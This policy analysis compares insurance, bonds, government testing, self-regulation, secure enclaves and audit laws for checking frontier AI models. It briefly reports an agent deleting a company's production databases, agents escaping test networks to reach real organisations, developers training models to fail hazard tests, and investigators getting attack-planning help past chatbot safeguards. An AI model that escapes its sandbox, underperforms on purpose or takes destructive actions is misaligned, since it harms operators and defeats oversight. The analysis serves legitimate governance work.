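With liability insurance, the developer pays a premium and the insurer compensates people the model harms, up to a limit. The premium can give the developer a reason to be careful. In this invented example, two developers each want to insure against a $100 million loss, and the insurer adds 25% to the average loss to cover its costs and profit.

| | Basic precautions | Better isolation and monitoring |
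|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss each year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average loss per year | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Premium | $2.5 million | $625,000 |

The safer developer saves $1,875,000 a year, so the extra precautions pay for themselves if they cost less than that. But if the insurer cannot tell the two developers apart, it will charge them similar premiums, and the careful one will subsidise the careless one. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else pays for accidents. Insurers usually limit this effect by making the customer pay the first part of any loss.

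The incentive nearly disappears when the possible harm is much larger than the developer's assets. Suppose a company with $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its average loss is $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to the public and $5 million to the company. If the company holds a policy that pays at most $50 million, the same safeguard reduces the insurer's average loss by $25,000 a year.

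Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price. Suppose five developers have operated for four years without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 20 company-years are consistent with any annual risk per developer from zero to about 14%. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover could be between nothing and about $140 million a year. Even this range may be too narrow, because it assumes that next year's models will be no more dangerous than last year's.

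One faulty model can also harm thousands of insured companies at once. If 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If they all depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing everywhere, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion if the model fails.

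### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear power station. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, the operator of a large reactor must buy as much private insurance as is available. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all such reactors contribute to a shared fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The law also caps total liability and leaves Congress to decide how to deal with any harm above the cap.

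With a shared fund, victims' compensation does not depend on one operator's solvency. The fund also gives each operator a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. A similar fund could work for the leading AI developers, since there are few of them and they already have the technical knowledge to question one another's precautions. But with so few contributors, each would have to promise a lot of money.

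The liability cap weakens operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because they do not pay for harm above it. AI would also be harder to insure than nuclear power. Reactors have known locations and operators, whereas investigators may struggle to show which model contributed to a cyberattack, and a developer cannot control copies of its published weights. The United States also licenses and inspects reactors rather than relying on insurance alone to keep them safe.

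### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, although AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (Auger, 2025) gives two of the insurers' reasons: AI models are hard to audit, and it is often unclear whether the developer, the company using the model or someone in between is responsible for a loss.

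In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American insurance policy wording introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes the broadest clause, which excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 filings of generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

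Cyber insurers moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading companies now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. However, the cover is often small. A policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. A policy may also cover only unauthorised access. Such a policy might not have paid in April 2026, when a coding agent at the company PocketOS used valid credentials and deleted its production databases in nine seconds.

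Developers of the most advanced models need far more cover than anyone sells. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while specialist insurers estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The Munich Re policy would cover at most 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Before its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Some people in the industry want the American government to cover losses above a certain level. This would resemble the nuclear arrangement only if developers also had to contribute.

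### Bonds and warranties

A developer that posts a bond sets aside money, or pays a financial firm to guarantee it, and loses the money if a specified event occurs. A bond can deter carelessness more directly than insurance because the developer bears the loss itself. The bond also guarantees that the money exists. However, the developer cannot use that money for anything else, so most companies could not afford a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe.

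A warranty is a promise in a contract to compensate the customer if the product doesn't work as described. It costs little to offer and ties up no money, but it is worth only as much as the developer can pay. It usually protects only the buyer, not a stranger whose computer the model attacks.

Insurance and bonds work best when the parties can easily establish whether the event happened. A court could take years to decide whether a model caused serious harm, but it is much easier to establish that a developer could not prove that the tested model produced a particular answer. Zero-knowledge proofs and financial guarantees can support each other in such cases. South and colleagues suggest paying a customer from escrow, money held by a third party, when the developer fails a challenge. If each challenge costs c and has a probability p of exposing a substituted model, a reward of c/p covers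 the customer's costs on average. At $10 per challenge and a 1% chance of success, the reward would be $1,000.

The bond itself has to be much larger, because the developer's expected loss must exceed what it gains by cheating. If secretly serving a cheaper model saves $2 million and customers have a 10% chance of noticing, only a bond of more than $20 million makes cheating unprofitable. More frequent checks reduce the bond needed, so the cheap spot checks from recent research are more useful than their weaker evidence might suggest.

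### When an insurer demands tests

A financial guarantee compensates people for harm or deters it, but does not by itself show what a model can do. A developer might buy insurance because its model is safe or because it worries that the model is not. The public can learn more if the insurer tests the model first. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make mistakes, which amounts to an audit.

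Relying on an insurer's evaluation can be efficient for a customer, who does not have to repeat the work. Transparency is limited, because the insurer has no general duty to publish the tests, and a certificate of insurance shows neither the results nor the price. Security depends on how the insurer gets its information. A questionnaire exposes few secrets but relies on the developer's word, while testing with deep access carries the same risks as any other outside evaluation.

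Insurers also test for the losses they might have to pay. A $50 million policy against errors gives an insurer good reason to measure how often a model gives wrong answers, but little reason to spend months finding out whether it could help someone build a weapon. A customer or regulator using an insurer's assessment should ask which harms the policy excludes, what the insurer tested and which model version it covers. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, so a developer that updates its model without telling the insurer may have no cover.

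## One model taken through each arrangement: a worked comparison

Suppose a developer plans to release a new AI model in 30 days. Before then, somebody has to test whether it could help people make dangerous chemicals or break into computer networks. The first test is a set of 600 secret questions on hazardous chemistry. The second is a long cyber task in which the model works as an agent and tries to take over a simulated company network.

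The case is invented, but both tests have real counterparts. The chemistry test has 600 questions, as does DualChem, the benchmark Scale AI built with the US testing centre. According to FedScoop, DualChem's questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. The cyber task resembles Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest simulated network.

Figures marked "sourced" come from published work, and those marked "assumed" are made up for the example. Any result calculated from an assumed figure is also assumed.

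### Thirty days in each arrangement

Both tests already exist when the 30 days begin, which is a generous assumption because the UK institute took five months to build Zero Energy (sourced). Two experts each spend 15 minutes grading every chemistry answer (assumed), for a total of 300 hours, or about 38 working days. The model attempts the cyber task 12 times, and an expert spends two days reading the record of each attempt (assumed), which adds 24 days. The two tests take 62 expert days, which cost $62,000 at $1,000 a day (assumed). Computing costs much less, since the UK institute's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 (sourced).

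In the government-led version, the developer voluntarily sends a copy of the model to a government facility. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, allows up to 30 days of such access (about 21 working days) before the model goes to trusted partners (sourced). The evaluators need 40 extra expert days to arrange access, secure the machines and learn how to get the model's best performance (assumed). That brings the total to 102 expert days, which five people can just complete in time. If the model arrives a week late, the same work needs seven people.

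Under self-regulation, the developer writes its own 600 questions and cyber task and runs them on its own machines. Planning and approval take an assumed 10 extra expert days. Ten employees can finish the 72 days of work in eight working days, which leaves almost three weeks to fix any problems they find.

In the attested-hardware version, an outside evaluator runs the chemistry questions in a secure enclave. The model is assumed to fit on one graphics processor, which favours this arrangement because the largest models would not fit. This version omits the cyber task because the whole simulated network would have to fit inside the enclave. The legal agreements and code review take 60 expert days, or 20 working days for three people (assumed, as Trask and colleagues give no figure). Four experts then need 10 working days to grade the answers, so the result arrives 12 days after the planned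 release. A second test between the same parties might need only 10 expert days of review (assumed) and finish in 14 working days.

In the insurance version, the developer buys a policy that pays up to $50 million, the most Munich Re offers for errors by AI models (sourced). The insurer puts the chance of paying the full amount at 1% a year and adds 25% for its costs and profit (both assumed), so the premium is $625,000. Two examiners spend 10 working days on the model (assumed). They mainly measure how often it makes ordinary mistakes, since the policy covers those, and run neither of the two tests.

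| | Government-led evaluation | Self-regulation | Attested hardware | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer and the government facility | The developer | The developer, with a protected copy in the enclave | The developer |
| Who sees the questions | The government's evaluators | The developer | The outside evaluator | Nobody, as the insurer uses other tests |
| On whose word the result rests | The public body's | The developer's | The chip makers' and the attestation verifier's for the run, the evaluator's for the grades | The insurer's, with up to $50 million at stake (sourced) |
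| What the public learns | Whatever the government publishes | What the developer puts in its system card | The signed result, if the agreement allows | At most, that a policy exists |
| Time | 21 working days (assumed; the 30-day limit is sourced) | 8 working days (assumed) | 30 working days, for chemistry only (assumed) | 10 working days (assumed) |
| Cost | $104,000 (assumed) | $74,000 (assumed) | $98,000 plus a little computing (assumed) | $625,000 a year (assumed) |

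The first three versions cost similar amounts, and a large developer would hardly notice the difference. The premium is much higher, but most of it pays for expected claims. Only $125,000 of it goes to the insurer's profit and costs, including the cost of the examination.

The public could learn very little from the government's test, since even the rules of the voluntary scheme were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public could learn more from self-regulation in this case, though the developer would choose what to disclose.

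### Four things that go wrong

So far, everyone has been honest and nothing has failed. The table summarises what happens when one fault at a time enters the case.

| Fault | Government-led evaluation | Self-regulation | Attested hardware | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer submits a weaker model | Reveals it if evaluators test the released version | Misses it | Reveals it if customers can check the model's fingerprint | Misses it, unless a claim leads to an investigation |
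| The questions leak | Prevents a leak to the developer, but not by officials | Misses it | Prevents a leak to the developer if the evaluator can check all the code | Misses it |
| Officials are pressed to soften a finding | Misses it | Avoids officials, but managers can press staff | Reveals altered answers, but misses softened grades or wording | Misses it |
| The agent escapes | May reveal it late | May reveal it late | Does not run the cyber task | Misses it until someone reports a loss |

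#### The developer submits a weaker model

The model that customers receive may be more capable than the one the evaluators tested. This could happen without fraud if the developer continues training the model during the 30 days. Under self-regulation, nobody outside the company is likely to notice. An enclave records the tested model's fingerprint, but that helps only if someone can compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale.

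The government can test the public version after release. Suppose the submitted model answers 50% of the chemistry questions correctly and the released one 67%, roughly the typical and best scores on DualChem (sourced). If evaluators ask the released model 200 of the questions, they have about a 94% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 questions, the chance falls to about 70%. Evaluators can't count on a question staying secret once they send it through the developer's interface, so this check uses up part of the test. The public version's safety filters could also block correct answers and hide the gap.

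A public body can also test without announcing itself. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes such tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators used Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms responded, in some cases by suspending accounts, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing.

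A developer cannot prepare a special model for a tester it does not recognise. But GAO tested the safeguards of released products rather than a model's full ability before release. It also accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

An insurer has a financial reason to look for a substitution after a large claim, because it may not have to pay if the developer changed the model without disclosing the change. This could discourage cheating, but the insurer would discover the substitution only after the harm had occurred.

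#### The questions leak

A leak can make the model look either more or less dangerous than it is. If the questions and their answers get into the training data by accident, the model will probably score higher. Trask and colleagues cite 2026 research in which larger models' scores were inflated more. A dishonest developer would more likely train the model to refuse or fail these 600 questions while leaving the rest of its chemistry knowledge intact.

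The government facility keeps the questions from the developer, although an official or contractor could still leak them. The enclave offers similar protection if the evaluator can check all the developer's code, which was not possible in Google's trial.

Under self-regulation, the developer already knows the test questions. The team that writes the test could still hide them from the team that trains the model, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so. An insurer that relied on the developer's score would base its premium on a misleading number.

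Holding back 100 of the 600 questions (assumed) could expose such training, because the model would refuse nearly all of the other 500 but answer many of those held back. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult and sensitive.

#### Officials are pressed to soften a finding

Suppose the model answers 402 of the 600 questions correctly (67%), and the government treats a score of 60% or higher as dangerous. An official who wants the model released asks the graders to recheck the borderline answers. If they mark 43 correct answers as wrong, the score falls just below the threshold.

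Outsiders who see only the final report will miss this. A similar concern arises in practice with the American centre's informal reporting to the White House. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An enclave could sign the model's original answers before anyone grades them. A second expert who regraded 50 randomly chosen answers would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 43 changes. One disagreement would prove little, because honest experts also differ, but several in the same direction would justify regrading the whole set. The signature would not help if officials kept the answers secret, or if they accepted the grades but described the danger in milder language.

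Self-regulation avoids political pressure on public evaluators but exposes employees to commercial pressure instead. An insurer has less reason to accept a softened finding because its own money is at stake, but its assessment would be private and so would not correct the public one.

#### The agent escapes its environment

During the cyber task, the agent finds a mistake in the network settings and reaches a real company. None of the four arrangements rules this out by itself, and both government and company tests reached real organisations in July 2026.

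Much depends on how quickly someone notices the escape. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while the UK institute took up to three days to notice its July incident (both sourced). With a three-day delay, the run in this case could end more than two days before anyone noticed the escape.

The enclave version leaves out the cyber task, so it avoids the fault but provides no evidence about the model's hacking ability. Insurance could compensate the company that the agent attacked, if the policy covers harm during testing. An insurer could also require a closed network and live monitoring before selling the policy. That would help prevent an escape, but the developer would still have to make the precautions work.

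### When a delay pays

The enclave result arrives after the planned release, and any of the other tests could also overrun. Waiting is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

extra chance of detection × chance of a serious flaw × harm avoided > days of delay × cost per day

Suppose waiting 30 days costs $10 million a day, the model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and testing during that time raises the chance of finding the flaw by 30 percentage points. The delay costs $300 million and has a 0.6% chance of catching a flaw that evaluators would otherwise miss. It is worth the cost if the flaw would cause more than $50 billion of harm ($300 million ÷ 0.006).

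| Change to the example, with the other inputs unchanged (all assumed) | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| No change | $50 billion |
| 5 days of delay | $8.3 billion |
| $1 million a day | $5 billion |
| 10% chance of a serious flaw | $10 billion |
| 0.2% chance of a serious flaw | $500 billion |
| 60 points of extra detection | $25 billion |
| 10 points of extra detection | $150 billion |
| The developer fixes only half the flaws that the tests find | $100 billion |

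The answer depends so much on the inputs that a confident yes or no would be misleading. The chance of a flaw is as hard to estimate here as it is for insurers. The $50 billion figure is not absurd, though. Specialist insurers have estimated the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars (sourced), although those estimates are not for a single faulty model.

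The five-day figure assumes that the evaluators learn as much in five days as they would in 30. If they gain only half the extra detection in the first five days, the break-even harm for those days is $16.7 billion. The break-even harm for the other 25 days, judged separately, is $83.3 billion. A short delay can be worthwhile even when a long one is not, so the evaluators should run the most informative tests first.

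Starting earlier helps even more. The government's test fits into the 30 days before release, so it causes no delay. If it adds the same 30 points of detection, it is worth its $104,000 cost for any harm above about $17 million. The enclave test overruns by 12 days, which raises its break-even harm to about $20 billion for the same detection. This comparison favors the enclave, because the enclave test covers only chemistry.

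The developer and the public can also disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile. Suppose the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. It would then need to expect $500 billion of total harm before the 30-day delay was worth the cost to it. Some of the $10 million a day may also be revenue that the developer loses to a competitor, which is not necessarily a loss to society. A regulator should therefore ask what the daily figure includes before accepting it as an argument against testing.

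### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* makes a broader comparison of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models already in use, such as checking customers' identities, filtering outputs and switching a model off. Ansari rates the role each could play in four scenarios: domestic regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation, and governance by cloud platforms or marketplaces. A mechanism is a "lever" if it is central to the scenario, "supporting" if it helps, "irrelevant" if it has no useful role, and "blocked" if it conflicts with how the scenario is organised.

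| Scenario | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| International agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation comes last, and it stays last under any scoring that credits only levers and supporting mechanisms and gives a lever at least as much credit as a supporting mechanism. Its only lever is making a model's written reasoning available for monitoring, which companies can agree to do without a law. Three mechanisms (enclave attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware-backed certificates) are blocked because Ansari's definition of self-regulation excludes an independent body to certify them. An industry that set up accredited laboratories could earn better ratings. But even if all three became supporting mechanisms,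 self-regulation would still have one lever, compared with at least five in each of the other scenarios.

This agrees with the four-fault test, where self-regulation did badly because outsiders could check so little. But the ratings do not consider time or cost, on which the developer's own test did well, or treat insurance or attested hardware as separate scenarios. Reporting the results of capability evaluations is the mechanism closest to the invented case. Ansari rates it as supporting under self-regulation and domestic regulation, and as a lever only under international agreement, where countries could set up a shared body to verify the results. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that a government would test this model better than its developer.

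The ratings are also one author's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for technical readiness and gave the same rating on five, but nobody independently checked the scenario ratings in the table. The ratings describe products available in May 2026 and could change as companies develop new ones.

### A simulation of the evaluation market

A simulation could run the same developers through different arrangements many times. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that could be adapted for this, but it does not compare the arrangements. The simulation follows six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers for 40 monthly rounds. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the strategic decisions for the developers, funders and regulator.

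The software includes settings for a light-touch American regulator, a precautionary European one and a "balanced" one, but every reported run uses the balanced setting. Dave and colleagues also outline, but have not run, a study of whether audits make developers keep voluntary safety promises.

They studied whether an evaluator should keep its test secret. They measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model served the customers whose needs most closely matched that benchmark. In the runs with language models, moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. The private tests rewarded a slightly different mix of skills, which sometimes favoured abilities that developers had already concentrated on.

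This could affect the chemistry test. In an invented example, a model scores 0.5 for chemical knowledge and 0.8 for general reasoning. If knowledge counts for 80% of a public test and reasoning for 20%, the model scores 0.56. If the secret version weights them at 60% and 40%, the model scores 0.62, although it knows no more chemistry. Before using the 600 questions, an evaluator should therefore check that they measure the dangerous knowledge and not just skill at solving puzzles. An enclave would keep the questions secret but would not change what they measure.

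Dave and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an evaluator charged developers for each attempt at its tests. Developers could make up to 10 attempts a round and benefit from the best score. In both runs with language models, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly, by 0.011 and 0.008. One would expect this when developers can pay for more chances, but two runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Dave and colleagues present all their results as hypotheses to test in real markets, since the outcomes depend on the skills, customer needs and scoring rules they built into the simulation.

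## Combining government authority, private auditors and technical guarantees

In the worked comparison, no single arrangement handled every fault. A designer can combine arrangements so that one makes up for another's weakness, but each combination has its own failure points.

### Government evaluators inside attested hardware

A secure enclave would let a government test a model without holding the weights or revealing its test questions to the developer. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has tested a small Google model this way.

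The American testing centre's work with OpenMined is at an earlier stage. The centre announced their research agreement on 27 March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the agreement covers cases where the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives AI's effects on workers and productivity as examples of what to measure, but names no developer or model. The agreement is therefore a sign of interest, but not yet evidence that the centre can test a leading model in an enclave.

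A government could run such a test in five steps:

1. The government and the developer agree on the model version, the test and the terms of publication.
2. They rent an enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the result.
3. They approve each other's code and run the test as in the Google trial, but check the chip makers' signatures directly. The enclave sends the signed answers only to the government.
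4. Two groups of experts grade the answers separately, one of them from outside government.
5. The government publishes the score and the model's fingerprint, and later checks that the developer sells the same model.

The developer can stop this procedure at the first step unless the law lets the government require it, as the EU's AI Act does. The second step is difficult if the questions are classified, because security rules may keep them off a commercial cloud. The government could put the enclave in its own facility, but it would then have physical access to the machine that holds the weights, which makes an enclave easier to attack. The developer would again have to trust the government, though less than if it handed over an unprotected copy of the weights.

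Checking the code is also hard. In the Google trial, the evaluators accepted some code they could not inspect. A government is better placed than a private tester to insist on inspection, since it can assign staff with security clearances and make them legally liable for leaking trade secrets. At the end of the procedure, officials could still soften the grades or delay publication. The outside graders make this harder only if they can say publicly that their score differed.

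Many important tests do not fit in an enclave at all.

| What the government wants to know | Can an enclave run the test? | What else the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know dangerous chemistry? | Yes, if the model fits | Experts to grade the answers |
| Can it take over a company's network? | Only if the whole simulated network fits too | Otherwise, a closed test range |
| Is it hiding an ability? | Partly, using checks that both sides approve in advance | White-box access to follow up odd results |
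| Does it help a beginner make a weapon? | It can host the model, but not the study | A comparison of people working with and without the model |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | No | Records, internal messages and interviews |

White-box investigation is poorly suited to an enclave because investigators do not know in advance what they will want to look at. Each new look at the model's internal activity would need new code and the developer's approval, and a detailed view could reveal parts of the weights. Investigators can work more easily on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, in which the people who see a firm's secrets take no part in decisions where they could misuse them.

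Human investigation also finds faults that no test of the model would reveal. The researchers who found holes in OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, had access to its internal code and staff. A government with enough staff could therefore use the enclave for its secret question sets and send people to the company for the rest of the evaluation.

### Private auditors under public authority

Most governments do not have enough skilled people. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private firms do much of the regulatory work under government control. They argue that there is a technical deficit, in that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn public goals into technical rules quickly enough. They also see a democratic deficit, in that industry standards let private companies make choices about values that citizens should make through their governments. Clark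 works for Anthropic, which is part of the industry the proposal would regulate.

In a regulatory market, the government sells nothing and writes few detailed rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as the rate at which banks' systems approve fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
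2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. A bank's regulator might automatically sample its transactions, for example.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome.

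Competition is supposed to reward the regulator that achieves the outcome with the least burden on the company. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a small state could use expertise it could not afford to build.

Licensing private regulators should work best where failures are frequent and easy to count. If banks under one regulator let through twice as much fraud as banks under another, the government will soon notice. But AI developers could go ten years without a catastrophe under either a lenient or a strict regulator. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which takes the technical skill it was short of in the first place. It could partly solve this by giving every applicant a model with a planted fault and licensing the applicants that find it.

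Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe a version for AI developers in which licensed "independent verification organisations" design and run the tests. Hadfield and Freedman expect developers to want verification because it could help them in court, lower their insurance premiums and win them government contracts. Freedman heads Fathom, which sponsored California's law on such bodies, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Their article is therefore partly an argument for that law.

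#### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law goes further than earlier California and New York laws by requiring yearly independent audits, and that Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 1 January 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must hire an auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of such models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

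The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict copying and note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check later. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

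The act requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. But the developer chooses its own capability thresholds, and the act does not require the auditor to test a model, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

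A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for refusing the Commission access to a model would be at least 15 times as large for the same company.

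The act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but defines the term narrowly. If an agent breaks into another company but injures no one and causes no more than $1 billion of damage, the incident counts only if the agent deceived its developer to get around the controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear how many of the July 2026 incidents would have qualified. The act's protection for safety staff is more useful, because a developer cannot forbid them to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so.

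A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following an equivalent federal rule, if there is one that requires independent audits at least as strict as the act's. The White House accord of September 2026 would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary.

#### What California set up

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one. A designated organisation must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and any governance changes, but it does not have to report what it found at each company.

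Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote the law, and his office calls it the first of its kind in the country. Virginia had approved a bill on a framework for verification organisations five months earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes one that would have shielded them from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Developers therefore have much less reason to volunteer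 for audits, but a lenient auditor cannot sell them protection from lawsuits.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law (full rules in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors cannot audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the work being audited. They must tell the company what they did not examine and where they lacked access. They must also give the company their report, but the law does not require them to publish it.

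An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Neither state has built a complete regulatory market.

| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety goal | The government | Largely the developer, in its own framework | Nobody, as these laws set no safety outcome |
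| Who approves the auditor | The government, by licence | Nobody, though the act requires competence | The state, by designation or registration |
| Whether companies have to hire one | Yes | Yes, if they are large developers | No |
| What can happen to a bad auditor | It loses its licence | The act sets no procedure | It loses its designation or registration |

The Illinois and California laws could work together, because a developer that needs an Illinois audit could hire an organisation that California has designated. Illinois would then benefit from California's vetting. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards future audit rules.

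### Do auditors compete to please the companies that pay them?

In Illinois the developer pays the auditor, and California's laws allow this. Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, but the developer can still choose a different auditor the next year. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, adds that it is nearly impossible to be a purely independent evaluator today.

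In a hypothetical example, an auditor has five clients, each paying $1 million a year, and expects to keep each for another five years. If it reports a serious fault at one client and that client leaves, it loses $5 million in future fees. If it hides the fault and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and all $25 million. The auditor therefore has a financial incentive to hide the fault whenever the chance of discovery is below 20% (5 ÷ 25).

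| Change to the example | Chance of discovery needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Ten clients | 10% |
| Two clients | 50% |
| An honest report drives the client away only half the time | 10% |
| The regulator suspends the auditor for one year instead of removing its licence | 100% |
| The client cannot dismiss the auditor during a fixed, non-renewable five-year term | 0% |

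The calculation leaves out honesty, professional pride and legal liability, which restrain many auditors, but it still shows why AI is a difficult case. Six companies signed the White House accord. If three auditors shared them equally, each would have two clients and could hardly afford to lose one. The objection is therefore sound under present laws, though four remedies could weaken it to different degrees.

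Accreditation helps buyers most. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, would build it first because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. If auditors can lose their accreditation, they face a larger penalty when caught in misconduct, but accreditation does not make them more likely to be caught. California's procedure for removing an auditor from the registry starts with a report of misconduct, so a secret agreement between an auditor and its client might never be discovered.

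Rotating auditors removes much of their reason to protect a contract, as the last row of the table shows. However, knowledge is lost, since a new auditor may need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Having the new auditor work beside the old one for a few months would save some of this knowledge. The new auditor would also have a reason to look for what its predecessor missed. Rotation does little about an individual auditor who hopes for a job at the company, so it needs to be combined with a waiting period before such moves, like the one California dropped. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for auditors joining companies and for company staff becoming auditors.

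Under pooled funding, developers would pay a levy and a public body would choose and pay the auditors, so auditors would not depend on the developers they audit for payment. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of running its act, and it could extend that fee. At $1 million an audit, six developers would need a pool of $6 million a year, which is more than half the American testing centre's budget but little to companies of this size. The auditors would then have a reason to please the public body, and a government that wanted a model released could choose auditors likely to approve it. A board with members from outside the government would reduce that risk.

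Public review directly raises the chance of discovering softened reports. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. If it caught 80% of the softened reports it re-examined, it would have to re-examine at least 62.5% of all audits to reach the 50% chance of discovery required for an auditor with two clients. That would be impossible in accounting, but with only six large developers it means four audits a year, and the reviewers could do all six. They would need the unredacted reports, which Illinois does not require developers to hand over.

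Of the four, a fixed term combined with a full public review changes the auditor's incentives most, and neither state requires either one.

### Scrutiny that rises with risk

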